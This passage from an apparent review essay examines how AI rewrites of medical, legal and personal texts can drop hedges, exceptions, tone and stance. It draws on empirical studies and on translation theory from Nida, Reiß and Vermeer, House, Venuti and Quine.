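Google compared AI versions with difficult originals, while Guo and colleagues compared them with summaries people had already written for the public. Both results make sense if an AI simplification is easier to understand than a research paper but harder than a good human summary. A study's author knows which details a lay reader needs, even when they aren't in the abstract.

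*RELAY* also compared AI summaries with human ones, so its result is harder to reconcile with that of Guo and colleagues. But *RELAY* used GPT-5.2, a much later model than GPT-4, and the model had the test questions. *RELAY*'s readers also had a conversation before they read anything. Any of these differences could have reversed the result, so *RELAY* is not good evidence that AI summaries are now better than human ones. The GPT-4 study is too old to show that they are still worse. A better comparison would test a current model against human authors, using questions that neither had seen.

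### Feeling better informed

Some recent experiments did not test comprehension. In *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations*, Seo, Yook and colleagues (2026) studied how manufacturers explain digital therapies, which are software programs that treat a condition. They ran one experiment on an insomnia therapy and another on a nicotine dependence therapy, each with 500 online panel members who had sleep problems or smoked. Half read the manufacturer's explanation and half read GPT-4o's simplification of it. Everyone rated their own understanding from 0 to 4 before and after reading.

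| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Insomnia, original | 1.34 | 1.38 |
| Insomnia, simplified | 1.29 | 1.61 |
| Nicotine, original | 1.32 | 1.35 |
| Nicotine, simplified | 1.30 | 1.55 |

Reading the original texts barely changed how well people thought they understood the therapies. GPT-4o's simplified versions helped more, but their readers still rated their own understanding below the middle of the scale. The simplified versions also had bold type and clearer paragraphs, while the originals were plain text, so the layout may explain some of the improvement. Three psychiatrists confirmed that the simplified texts kept the medical meaning. However, Seo and colleagues acknowledge that people can feel they understand a treatment without understanding how to use it.

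Hospital trials may leave the same gap. *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* (Hasani, Richter and colleagues, 2025) describes plans for two trials in Dresden, each with 300 neurosurgery patients. Half the patients receive an AI-written, human-checked version of their referral or discharge letter before they talk to the doctor. The main outcome is how patients rate that conversation. Patients also answer a single question about how well they understood, but the protocol lists no test of what they know, so a patient who misread the instructions for recovering at home could still count as a success.

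People may also misjudge how much a summary has influenced them. *First Impressions* (2026) tested this in an experiment where participants made choices using user reviews and AI summaries of those reviews. The AI summary was the stronger influence about twice as often as participants ranked it as the stronger one. Many were sceptical of the summaries but followed them anyway, which suggests that a general warning about AI might have little effect.

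### Does a missing hedge change what readers believe?

Readers notice hedges. *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (Bott, Bratton and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments in which people read news reports with or without caveats, such as a call for further research. They judged the reports with caveats to be more cautious, but just as interesting and easy to understand. This weakens the case for cutting caveats to hold a reader's attention. Peters and colleagues found that readers also take hedged findings to apply less widely than those stated as generics.

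Hedges can also affect whether people accept a claim. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), participants worked with an AI system that was sometimes wrong. When the researchers added hedges only to its wrong statements, acceptance of those statements fell from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of the correct ones hardly changed (79% and 74%). If the same effect held for medical rewrites, deleting a hedge from a weak finding could lead about one more reader in four to accept it. But the comparison covered only 36 wrong statements, and accepting a partner's statement in a shared task is different from believing a medical finding.

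Misplaced hedges may do harm. In another version of the experiment, the system hedged according to its own uncertainty, and 69% of its hedges were on wrong statements. When it hedged a correct statement, acceptance dropped from 87% to 49%. The differences in this version were not statistically significant overall, but they suggest that adding "may" to every sentence would be a poor remedy.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, tested a situation closer to reading a rewrite. Participants read either original texts or versions that a model had passed on 100 times. They found the passed-on versions more credible and polished but remembered fewer facts from them. Those versions had lost quotations, attributions and many facts as well as hedges, so the experiment can't show how much of the extra credibility came from the missing hedges.

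*Claims of causality in health news*, a randomised trial of press releases, cites experimental evidence that spin in news stories affects how even clinicians interpret findings. The paper also notes that nobody had tested what would happen to public health if news claims generally matched their evidence.

A direct test of calibrated belief would be fairly simple. Researchers could give people the stroke trial's conclusion with and without "may", ask how likely it is that the drug prevents strokes, and compare their answers with those of statisticians who had read the full result. None of the comprehension studies above included such a question.

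Keeping the original wording may not prevent misreading. *Causal theory error in college students' understanding of science studies* describes a general human tendency to see a cause behind events that occur together. A parent who reads that fathers' conversations about weight are "linked to" dieting in adolescents may conclude that the conversations cause the dieting, even though the sentence is accurate. A rewrite could prevent this by adding another explanation, such as that fathers may be more likely to discuss weight with children who already diet. But if the source doesn't mention that possibility, the rewrite is adding a new claim.

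## Changes of tone, voice and stance

Readers of a medical finding rarely need to know how its authors felt. In a complaint, a personal story or an opinion piece, though, the writer's attitude is part of the message, and a rewrite can change it. In this invented example, a tenant drafts a message to a landlord:

> The boiler's been dead since Monday!! This is the third time I've asked. My kids are sleeping in their coats. Get someone here today or I'm calling the council.

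The tenant asks a model to make it more professional and sends the result:

> I am writing to follow up on my earlier requests regarding the boiler, which has not worked since Monday. My family is finding the cold difficult, and I would be grateful if you could arrange a repair at your earliest convenience.

The rewrite has a different register, which is the variety of language suited to a setting such as a courtroom or a chat between friends. Register conveys more than style. In the original, the exclamation marks show distress, the rudeness shows that the tenant has run out of patience, and the threat commits the tenant to doing something. Register also sets the relation between writer and reader. *Towards Clear, Simple, and Inclusive Legal Language* (Zimina-Poirot, Gledhill and Bouyé, 2025) makes this point about simplified legal texts. Here, the rewrite asks for the repair as a favour,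 although the tenant's draft treated it as something the landlord owes.

A formal register didn't require all these changes. "This is my third request. Please send someone today, or I will contact the council" is formal and keeps the deadline and the threat. One way to tell whether a change of register has changed the message is to ask whether the reader would act differently. Expanding "boiler's" to "boiler has" makes no difference to the landlord, but replacing "today" with "at your earliest convenience" could leave the family cold for another week. Anger is a harder case because the tenant may want to hide it. If so, the rewrite does what the tenant asked but gives the landlord a false impression.

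### More neutral essays

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 native English speakers in the US to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five wrote without AI, and 55 could use GPT-4o mini however they liked. The researchers classed 28 of the 55 as light users because they reported generating less than 40% of their text with the model and their chat logs supported this. They classed the other 27 as heavy users.

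GPT-4o then judged whether each essay argued for, argued against or stayed neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than in the group without AI. For example, if 30% of the essays written without AI had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been. The paper's introduction calls the result a "70% change" in stance, which a reader could easily misread as seven essays in ten becoming neutral.

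The study randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how much to use it. People without a strong opinion about money may be more willing to let a model write their essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. The researchers sorted people into groups before analysing the results, but that doesn't solve this problem. A fairer test would compare all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't. If light users wrote neutral essays as often as the group without AI, the increase in neutral essays across all 55 would be about 34%, which could easily be due to chance in such a small study.

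The study also had no earlier drafts to compare with the finished essays. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the heavy users' essays fail to convey the writers' actual opinions, but some of those writers may really have been undecided. The heavy users did rate their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than the group without AI rated theirs, but the two groups were about equally satisfied with their essays.

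### A "grammar" edit that reversed a reason

The same paper's second study does have source texts. In 2021, before ChatGPT's release, 86 university students wrote essays for or against self-driving cars, received feedback from an expert and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts and the feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. Their five instructions asked for a general revision, minimal edits, grammar corrections, completion or expansion.

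One student concluded that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku's grammar edit still concludes that America is not ready, but it changes the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which supports the opposite conclusion. The edit also drops "perhaps" and adds that the country should wait until it can introduce the cars efficiently enough to gain their advantages. The new ending makes the student's tentative doubt about the technology sound like impatience to have it.

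In another case, a student listed four arguments against self-driving cars before concluding in favour of them. GPT-5 mini's general revision reduced the four to a remark that the technology is imperfect and needs development and regulation, then called continued investment and deployment "the responsible course". The essay still supported self-driving cars, but it became more one-sided and gained a policy recommendation.

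Such examples show what can happen, but not how often. The models also had conflicting instructions, since the expert feedback covered claims and evidence as well as wording. A model told to correct only the grammar may still follow advice on strengthening the argument. However, the researchers report that feedback generally made the models' revisions less alike.

The word counts are better evidence of a general change in voice. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%. The students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

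It is less clear whether models make arguments more cheerful. Abdulhai and colleagues found that the models used 37% to 54% more positive words but also 24% to 38% more negative ones, well short of the rough doubling that the paper's introduction describes. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) had other models improve the same students' essays and other collections of arguments, and found that the tone of the English texts became more negative. The two results may not conflict, because Huber and Niklaus used software that scores the overall tone of a text, while Abdulhai and colleagues counted emotional words.

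Huber and Niklaus also found that Llama 3.1, the strongest model they tested, mostly changed the structure of the students' first drafts by merging sentences. It merged sentences between five and six times per essay, but added or deleted a whole sentence less than once. Merging can change the meaning, because the model has to choose a word to join the two sentences and may add a "because" that the writer never intended.

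### Distance is not meaning

Abdulhai and colleagues base their broader claim about meaning on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model calculates from a text. Texts with similar content usually get similar lists. When the researchers plotted the essays' embeddings, the students' own revisions moved the essays a short distance in various directions. The models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, even when the models were told to make minimal edits.

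But embeddings also reflect vocabulary and style. If a model makes every essay more formal, their embeddings could all move in the same direction even if no essay's conclusion changes. The largest movements came from requests to complete or expand an essay, which require new content.

*Voice Under Revision* (Van Nuenen, 2026) used the same embedding program, MiniLM, to compare personal stories with their rewrites and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Similarity averaged 0.84 to 0.90, depending on the model, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts. Van Nuenen takes this as confirmation that the rewrites mainly changed the stories' form, not their content.

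Similar embeddings don't show that a rewrite has kept the original's stance. "The perks do not outweigh the cons" and "the cons do not outweigh the perks" contain exactly the same words and would probably have very similar embeddings, yet a voter who read one instead of the other could end up supporting the wrong side.

### Polishing angry messages

Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, measured whether a reader can still tell how the writer feels, which is closer to the tenant's problem. They took tweets, online comments, requests and reactions to news that people had already rated for qualities such as toxicity (roughly, hostility) and politeness. Four small, openly available models rewrote each message with the instruction "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning."

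This study also used models as readers. For each quality, Chen and Chen trained a program on original messages and human ratings, then compared how well its scores matched the ratings before and after the messages were polished. For toxicity, the correlation was 0.830 on the originals and 0.345 on Llama 3.1's versions, so 42% of the original correlation remained.

As a comparison, they translated every message into German and back. Back-translation also changes the wording, but nobody has asked for better writing.

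| Signal retained (%) | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 76 | 90 | 94 | 42 | 92 |
| Politeness | 90 | 95 | 97 | 67 | 89 |
| Distress | 98 | 98 | 101 | 86 | 98 |
| Emotional intensity | 95 | 99 | 98 | 93 | 93 |
| Empathy | 108 | 107 | 105 | 95 | 100 |
| Irony | 100 | 101 | 101 | 101 | 97 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 99 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
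| Topic | 99 | 99 | 99 | 98 | 98 |

A check for topic and sentiment would therefore detect almost nothing wrong with Llama's versions. Some of the loss arises because Llama changed 36% of the words, compared with 21% for back-translation and 10% for Qwen3 14B. Across all the conditions tested, the toxicity signal fell by 9.7 percentage points for each 10% of words changed. At that rate, back-translation should have lost about 20 points, but it lost only 8, so the choice of words to replace matters as well as the number.

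Llama removed profanity from 82% of the messages that contained it and repeated punctuation from 84%. A style guide would recommend removing both, but they also show hostility. Removing them can also remove content. In one message, "some drunk moron will start another one soon" became "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs", which omits both the insult and the claim that a drunk person will be to blame.

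Distress followed a different pattern. After Llama polished them, messages from calm writers seemed considerably more distressed, while those from distressed writers seemed only slightly more so. This narrowed the gap between the two groups, which could make it harder for a charity to decide whom to call back first.

Telling readers about the polishing may not help much. When Chen and Chen told a language model that a message had been polished and asked it to judge the original writer, the model recovered only 6% of the toxicity signal lost in polishing. Programs retrained on polished messages recovered 39%. People might do better, since they often know the sender, but Chen and Chen did not test them.

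Whether the loss is harmful depends on why the reader wants the information. Chen and Chen simulated a moderator who ranks messages by toxicity when half the writers have used Llama to polish theirs. The ranking caught 73% of the most hostile writers who had not polished their messages, but only 6% of those who had. Missing a polished message may not matter if the moderator's job is to spare other users from abuse, since the message is no longer abusive, but it is a serious failure if the job is to spot someone who might turn violent.

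Qwen3 14B's results show that a model can polish a message and keep most of these signals. However, it may have kept them only because it made few changes. Asking models to preserve tone worked for one model only by making it change almost nothing, and another did not follow the request. When asked to correct only grammar, spelling and punctuation, models changed just 3% to 6% of the words. This suggests that the large changes in the students' essays came partly from the expert feedback, although short messages also leave less to edit.

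### Personal stories

Van Nuenen tested larger commercial models on 300 first-person stories from sources such as Reddit posts and transcripts of oral histories. Van Nuenen separately asked each model to improve the story while preserving its meaning, to simply rewrite it, and to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone, then measured 13 markers of style, including contractions, first-person pronouns, word length and commas.

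With the first request, each of the 13 markers moved in the same direction in all three models. On average, contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while commas rose by 67%. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. The next table shows the average size of the shift across the 13 markers in standard deviations, a measure of how much the texts normally vary. A shift of 0.8 is conventionally considered large.

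| | Improve | Rewrite | Improve, preserving voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 1.57 | 0.97 |
| Average | 1.11 | 1.16 | 0.76 |

Asking models to keep the author's voice reduced the average shift by 32%. It limited what models add more than what they remove. The increases in emotional words and word length shrank by about 55%, but the loss of first-person pronouns shrank by only 10% to 15%.

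Many of these changes would pass the landlord test. One narrator's "I can't stop crying" became "I cannot stop crying", which is stiffer but reports the same thing. Other changes affect how the narrator relates to the events. Words such as "because" became rarer, so the narrators seem to explain less of their reasoning. Phrases such as "looking back" became more common, so the narrators seem to have already come to terms with what happened, though someone who posts on the day of a break-up may not have.

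Van Nuenen picked the longer examples for their large stylistic changes, so they aren't typical, but they do show rewrites adding new claims. In one, a health insurance executive suggests that people "try to go toward an area" with a broad perspective. Gemini's version changes this to "I always advise", which turns one piece of advice into a habit. In another, a narrator messages a stranger who seems upset and feels "the purest form of happiness" at having helped. Claude was asked to preserve the author's voice, but its version adds that the narrator felt "not proud, not accomplished", and the original mentions neither feeling. A researcher who later used that version as evidence of how people feel after helping a stranger would attribute Claude's words to the narrator.

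The voice request may have encouraged such inventions because it replaced the instruction to preserve meaning. Asking for both might have worked better.

### Legal exceptions and conditions

Changing the tone of a legal explanation can change what readers believe they are entitled to. Legal Cheek (2026) describes a law firm's AI tool that retells legal cases and doctrines in styles such as "Gen Z" and "Boomer". In the Boomer version, proprietary estoppel, a rule about promises concerning property, is what people used to call "keeping your word". But to have a claim, a person must also have relied on the promise and stand to lose as a result. For example, a son might have worked on the family farm for little pay because his father had promised to leave it to him. A son who had only received the promise could read the friendly Boomer version and wrongly expect to win.

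Ordinary plain language can cause the same problem. Zimina-Poirot and colleagues compare a clause from Britain's Equality Act 2010 with two simpler versions. Under the Act, treating someone differently because of age is not discrimination if the person responsible can show that the treatment was "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". ChatGPT's version requires that person to prove they had a good reason and their actions were "fair and reasonable".

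Suppose a gym bans everyone over 70 from its weights room to prevent injuries. Preventing injuries is a good reason, so many people would call the ban "reasonable". But whether it is "proportionate" also depends on whether the gym could have protected its members with a less discriminatory measure, such as a short training session. A 72-year-old who read only ChatGPT's version might give up a valid complaint.

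The version by Citizens Advice, a British advice charity, is even looser in one respect. It requires only a "good enough reason" and, unlike ChatGPT's version, doesn't mention who has to prove it. But it adds an example of a doctor's surgery that gives free flu jabs only to people over 65, who are more likely to become seriously ill. The example shows what kind of reason counts, which helps a reader more than "fair and reasonable" does.

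Exceptions and conditions are particularly easy to lose. For *JUDGEBERT*, Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo simplify 297 passages from Quebec insurance forms. One passage removes an exclusion from a home insurance policy "under the following conditions", which the simplified version changes to "under certain conditions". The source entails the new sentence, so a check for unsupported claims would pass it. But a policyholder reading it can't tell that the conditions are listed next, and may assume that they are met. The model received each passage separately, so its input did not include the list.

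Even a good synonym can change the meaning of an insurance policy. Beauchemin and colleagues point out that an "automobile" under Quebec law is moved by mechanical force, while a "vehicle" can also be moved by human force. Replacing "automobile" with "vehicle" could make a car insurance policy appear to cover a bicycle.

In *From Benchmarking to Reasoning*, Le (2026) counted such errors in AI explanations of Vietnamese law. Four older models each explained 60 complicated articles from the penal, civil and land codes to a layperson, twice per article, with a practical example. Law students rated each model's 120 explanations for accuracy and recorded the errors.

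| | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Grok-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exception or limit omitted | 22 | 19 | 23 | 21 |
| Core condition, right or duty omitted | 31 | 28 | 21 | 0 |
| Legal nuance lost by oversimplifying | 48 | 22 | 3 | 0 |
| All errors, including other types | 168 | 196 | 141 | 89 |
| Accuracy rating (out of 5) | 3.78 | 4.71 | 4.65 | 4.39 |

All four models omitted exceptions at about the same rate, roughly one for every six explanations, though they differed greatly on other errors. Le chose articles with many exceptions and conditions, so the rate would probably be lower for simpler laws. Asking the models for an example also caused errors that a plain rewrite would have avoided, including 110 examples with a wrong legal conclusion.

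Claude 3 Opus made the most errors but received the highest accuracy rating. According to Le, this is because it handled the simpler parts of each article well, which raised its score, but failed on the hardest parts. A citizen whose case falls under an exception needs those parts.

The students agreed fairly well on which errors were present (0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In the Quebec study, law students rated from 1 to 10 how well each passage kept its legal meaning, and their ratings agreed only slightly better than chance (0.10 on a similar scale). The tasks and texts differ, but it is probably easier to agree that an exception is missing than to agree on how much that matters.

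## What translators mean by fidelity

Even within English, replacing "automobile" with "vehicle" can change what an insurance policy covers. Many words have no exact counterpart in another language, so translators have long argued about what a faithful translation has to preserve. Their arguments also apply when a model rewrites a text for a patient or a child.

### The same words or the same effect

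Nida (1964), in *Principles of Correspondence*, distinguishes two goals for a translation. Formal equivalence stays as close as possible to the form and content of the source, so a poem is translated as a poem and each concept is matched with a corresponding concept. Dynamic equivalence aims to give new readers the same relationship to the message that the original readers had.

In the New Testament, Paul tells the Christians in Rome to greet one another with a "holy kiss". A formal translation keeps the kiss and adds a footnote explaining that this was a customary greeting. J. B. Phillips's version, Nida's example of a dynamic translation, has "give one another a hearty handshake all around". Modern readers will know what to do, but this wording drops "holy" and could make them think that early Christians shook hands.

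Swapping an image is safer when only one of its qualities matters. For readers who have never seen snow, Nida would accept "white as egret feathers" for "white as snow", if that is how they describe very white things. The swap works because the phrase uses snow only for its whiteness. It would make no sense in a weather report, which is about the snow itself.

Nida limits how far translators can change a text to get a reaction. Bible Research, a website critical of the method, reproduces a passage in which Nida defines a dynamic translation as "the closest natural equivalent" and requires it to reflect the source's meaning and intent. Nida also accepts that translators can't adapt some details. In parts of West Africa, people clear the path of a chief, and throwing a branch on it is a serious insult. Readers there may think the crowd spreading branches before Jesus is insulting him. Nida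 would leave the branches in and add a footnote.

Adaptation also depends on knowing the readers. Nida writes that Jívaro men in Ecuador generally wear their hair long while the women cut theirs short, which would make a verse against long hair on men hard to understand. Bible Research cites other accounts in which the women had waist-length hair too. A translator who trusted Nida's description might have changed the text to fit a custom its readers didn't have.

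It is also hard to know whether two audiences respond in the same way, especially if one of them lived long ago. Nida quotes the Victorian critic Matthew Arnold to support the idea that a translation should affect us as the original affected its first hearers. But according to Bible Research, Arnold never wrote the quoted sentence, which Nida found in another author's book. Arnold had advised translators against this aim, because nobody can tell how Homer affected the ancient Greeks.

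### Purpose before fidelity

Reiß and Vermeer (2014), in *Towards a General Theory of Translational Action*, rank fidelity below purpose. The book first appeared in German in 1984, and Vermeer wrote the part that sets out this theory. It uses the Greek word *skopos* for purpose and summarises the main rules in what it calls pseudo-formulas:

translation = f(purpose)

purpose = f(reader)

Here f means "depends on". A translation must serve its purpose, make sense to its readers and agree with its source, in that order of priority. Reiß and Vermeer use "fidelity" only for agreement with the source.

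On this view, no text has a single correct translation. Someone who translates the first chapter of Genesis as a magical text should reproduce the sound of the words, even if some of their meaning is lost, while someone who translates it to inform readers should put the meaning first.

A more troubling example is a medieval chronicle that reports a comet. People at the time took it as a sign of war and rushed to secure their belongings. A close translation turns frightening news into a story about superstition, because modern readers don't fear comets. To reproduce the fear, a translator could replace the comet with a declaration of war by a foreign power. Reiß and Vermeer acknowledge that translators today wouldn't do this, but insist that they could. A historian who relied on that translation would wrongly conclude that a foreign power had declared war.

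The same reasoning could justify overstating the result of the invented stroke trial. If a leaflet is meant to get people to take the drug, "cuts strokes by a third" may well work better than "may lower the risk". Reiß and Vermeer's requirement that a purpose be justifiable doesn't rule out the stronger wording, because preventing strokes is a good purpose. House (2001) objects in *Translation Quality Assessment* that the theory reduces the source to an "offer of information", which the translator is free to accept or reject.

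Christiane Nord, who translated the book into English, adds a duty of loyalty to the author, the readers and whoever commissioned the work. The German edition criticised three German translations of the *Odyssey*. Nord replaced them with two English translations that have the same flaw, which English readers can check for themselves. Her preface discloses the change, so it isn't meaning drift.

### Translations that look like translations

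House distinguishes overt from covert translation. Readers of an overt translation know the text was meant for other people and "eavesdrop" on it. A covert translation works like an original text in the new culture.

| Must the translation match the source in... | Overt | Covert |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Yes | No |
| Register | Yes | No |
| Genre | Yes | Yes |
| Function | Only indirectly, by giving access to the original function | Yes |

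In a covert translation, the translator applies what House calls a cultural filter, adjusting the text to the new readers' habits of communication. For example, German and English speakers differ in how direct they prefer to be, so a translator might soften a German hospital leaflet's "You must not drive for 24 hours" to "We would ask you not to drive for 24 hours." The filter has worked if English patients still take this as an order. But if they take it as a request, some will drive home, and the translation fails House's test because the leaflet's function has changed.

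House therefore wants evidence for every use of the filter. In House's view, translators should assume that the two cultures are compatible unless research shows a difference, and a text they alter without such evidence is only a "covert version".

Many of the rewrites people request from chatbots would not count as translations for House either. She calls popular accounts of specialist work, children's editions and abstracts "overt versions" because they add a new purpose or audience. This keeps the definition of translation clear but sets no standard for a summary written for a patient. It does suggest that labels matter, since readers will expect omissions in a text labelled "adapted for children" but probably not in one labelled "translation". House is less concerned with whether a person or a model wrote the text. In *An Interview with Juliane House*, she asks why anyone needs to distinguish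 AI translations from human ones, then accepts that teachers testing students do.

Lawrence Venuti, an American translator and scholar, objects to translations that read as if they were originally written in the reader's language, because they hide the translator's choices and make a foreign culture seem more like the reader's own. Nida quotes with approval Phillips's view that a real translation should not read like a translation, but Venuti considers it a fault when a translation reads that way. For Venuti, a faithful text lets readers notice its foreign origin.

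Nida reports that speakers of Shilluk, a language of the Sudan, describe repenting as spitting on the ground in front of someone. Translating this into English as "He repented" is clear but loses the Shilluk expression. "He spat on the ground in front of him" keeps the expression, but without a note most English readers would take it as an insult. A foreignising translation can therefore mislead as badly as a smooth one. House criticises Venuti's approach for a different reason, arguing that looking mainly for ideological changes makes it hard to tell a translation from any other text based on a source.

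### Is there ever one right translation?

The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that two ways of translating a whole language could both fit everything its speakers say and do, yet disagree with each other. In his example, a rabbit runs past, a speaker of an unknown language says "gavagai", and a linguist translates the word as "rabbit". But the word could also apply to brief stages in a rabbit's life or to still-attached parts of a rabbit, since these are present whenever a rabbit is. In a passage reproduced in Sacramento State's *Quine’s Argument Against the Idea of Linguistic Rules and/or Knowledge*, Quine points out that the linguist is assuming the speaker is enough like us to have a short word for whole rabbits.

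The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine* explains that Quine thought successful translation may be possible in more than one way. He judged communication by whether conversation runs smoothly and never doubted that successful translation happens, although people sometimes take his claim to mean that translation is impossible.

Quine made two separate claims about indeterminacy. The first, which the rabbit example illustrates, is that correct translations can differ on what individual words refer to while the sentence as a whole keeps the same import. Quine thought this had a "trivial proof". The second, stronger claim is that whole sentences could have correct translations with different overall imports. Quine later called this a conjecture, and it has no examples except perhaps very artificial ones. Dolan (1967) argued that Quine had left out some of the evidence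 relevant to choosing a translation, so indeterminacy doesn't follow.

None of this justifies changing "may lower the risk" to "lowers the risk". English speakers often accept the first claim while rejecting the second, and a good translation has to preserve such patterns of acceptance and rejection. Quine's argument is more of a problem for anyone who marks a translation wrong just because it differs from a single reference version.

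### What human translators tend to change

Human translators also change texts in regular ways. The best-known change is explicitation, stating something that the source leaves readers to infer. Blum-Kulka (1986), in *Shifts of cohesion and coherence in translation*, proposed that translating itself makes the links between parts of a text more explicit, whatever the two languages are.

A sentence from *The Jungle Book* shows how this can happen. Father Wolf hears a tiger making a noise and asks, "Does he think our bucks are like his fat Waingunga bullocks?" A German translation quoted by Reiß and Vermeer asks whether the tiger believes that the bucks are just as *stupid* as his fat oxen on the Waingunga *river*. Adding "river" helps German readers without changing the meaning. But Kipling never says how the bullocks differ from the bucks, and adding "stupid" implies that the difference is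 intelligence. Reiß and Vermeer point out that German readers think of an ox as a dumb animal, while an Indian bullock suggests strength and gentleness. They would have preferred the German word for buffalo.

Translators can also add a "because", as models sometimes do when they merge sentences. If "The trial ended early. Two patients had died" becomes "The trial ended early because two patients had died", the translation gives a cause that the source leaves open.

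*Cohesive Explicitation in Translations* lists four studies from the 1990s, on different language pairs, that support Blum-Kulka's hypothesis. It is hard to show that translation itself causes the change, because the new language's grammar requires some additions and others explain an unfamiliar place or custom. German writers might also use more connecting words than English writers do. Researchers can test this by comparing translations in both directions. If the difference between the languages fully explains the added words, translators into English should remove about as many connecting words as translators into German add. In *Response to Becher's Two Papers on the Explicitation Hypothesis*, Titik Murtisari (2014) replies to Becher, who found methodological problems in the supporting studies and wanted researchers to abandon the hypothesis.

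Researchers have proposed two other general tendencies. Simplification means that translations use plainer or less varied language than texts originally written in the same language, and normalisation means that they use more conventional phrasing. Both would make a distinctive author sound more ordinary. The evidence is mixed, partly because results vary with the languages and types of text studied. Translators may also carry over habits from the source language, which would make their phrasing less conventional. House describes a project in Hamburg whose hypothesis was that translations from English were bringing English conventions into German, making German texts more personal and less focused on content.

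If people and models make similar changes, a model's additions can't all be peculiar to language models. The additions can still be harmful, since a reader of the German *Jungle Book* gets an insult that Kipling didn't write.

### How translators check their work

Many translation companies and researchers use a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM. A reviewer marks each error and gives it a severity and a category, such as accuracy, terminology, grammar or style. A common weighting is 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, and a lower total is better.

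Suppose one translation of the stroke trial keeps "may" but has six clumsy phrases, while another reads well but drops "may". The first gets 6 penalty points. The second gets 5 if the reviewer considers the lost hedge a major error and 25 if the reviewer considers it critical, so it could rank just ahead of the first or far behind it. Which one ranks higher depends on whether the reviewer realises that a patient might act on the sentence. Reporting accuracy separately from style would help, because it would show that the first translation has no accuracy errors. Reviewers also need instructions about the translation's purpose, or they could mark "egret feathers" as a mistranslation.

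Researchers who use a questionnaire in several countries often check it by back-translation. A second translator, who hasn't seen the original, translates the new version back, and the team compares the result with the source. This catches many omissions and plain mistakes, and lets people who don't know the new language help check the translation.

Back-translation also tends to favour literal translations. A word-for-word Spanish version of the English questionnaire item "Do you feel blue?" asks whether people feel the colour blue, which makes little sense, but it translates back into English perfectly. A Spanish version that asks about sadness is translated back as "Do you feel sad?" and looks like a deviation. A skilled back-translator can also hide an error by guessing what the original must have meant.

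Committee review avoids some of these problems. Two or more people translate the questionnaire independently, then discuss their versions with a reviewer and settle on one. The discussion can expose an ambiguity that nobody would notice alone. But committee members are bilingual and usually well educated, so they may all understand a question that puzzles the people who will answer it. Good procedures therefore also test the translation with respondents, who explain in their own words what they think each question means.

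### Adapting a health programme

In public health, fidelity usually means delivering a programme as researchers tested it. Fit means suiting it to the people who will use it. The two can conflict when a programme moves to a community with a different culture.

Health researchers distinguish surface changes from deep ones. Surface changes affect visible features such as language, photographs, food and the meeting place. Deep changes respond to what shapes people's behaviour, including their beliefs about illness, their religion and who makes decisions in the family.

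Suppose a trial finds that a course on reading food labels lowers people's salt intake and blood pressure. In another community, most salt comes from sauces that grandmothers add while cooking. A surface adaptation translates the course and uses pictures of local dishes but still teaches label reading, which does little about the sauces. A deep adaptation invites the grandmothers and teaches them to cook with less sauce.

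Supporters of fidelity argue that researchers often don't know which parts of a programme make it work, so any change could remove an essential one. Supporters of fit reply that a programme nobody can use won't work. A common compromise is to keep the components thought to produce the effect and adapt the rest. In the salt example, however, people could disagree about whether the essential component is reading labels or eating less salt.

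The deep adaptation is probably the better programme for this community, but the trial didn't test it. Promising "This course lowers blood pressure" in a leaflet would apply the tested course's result to the adapted one. It would be more accurate to say that a similar course lowered blood pressure elsewhere and that the organisers have changed it to suit local cooking.

### Hedges and cultural references in machine translation

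Translating hedges creates a problem that rewriting them in the same language doesn't, because the other language may express doubt through grammar or use one word for two kinds of possibility. The invented examples below show translations that a model or a person could easily choose.

| Source | What it conveys | Tempting translation | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English: "may lower the risk" | It possibly lowers the risk | French: "peut réduire le risque" | This can also mean that the drug is able to lower the risk |
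| French news: "réduirait le risque" | It reportedly lowers the risk | "would reduce the risk" | A report now seems to depend on some unstated condition |
| German news: "soll das Risiko senken" | People say that it lowers the risk | "should lower the risk" | Someone else's claim becomes the writer's expectation |

Back-translation could miss all three. "Would reduce" translates back into French as "réduirait", the same word as in the source. Context usually shows which meaning the writer intended, so a model that receives the whole article is more likely to translate the word correctly than one that receives only the sentence.

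Sometimes a translation has to express more than its source. When Turkish speakers describe a past event, they normally choose between a verb ending for what they know directly and one for what they have heard or inferred. The English sentence "The medicine helped her" doesn't show which applies. A model translating it into conversational Turkish has to pick an ending, and may present hearsay as first-hand knowledge.

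Nida warns about "false friends" in closely related languages, such as English "demand" and French "demander", which means to ask. A mistranslation could turn a French tenant's polite request for a repair into a demand, the reverse of what happened to the tenant with the broken boiler.

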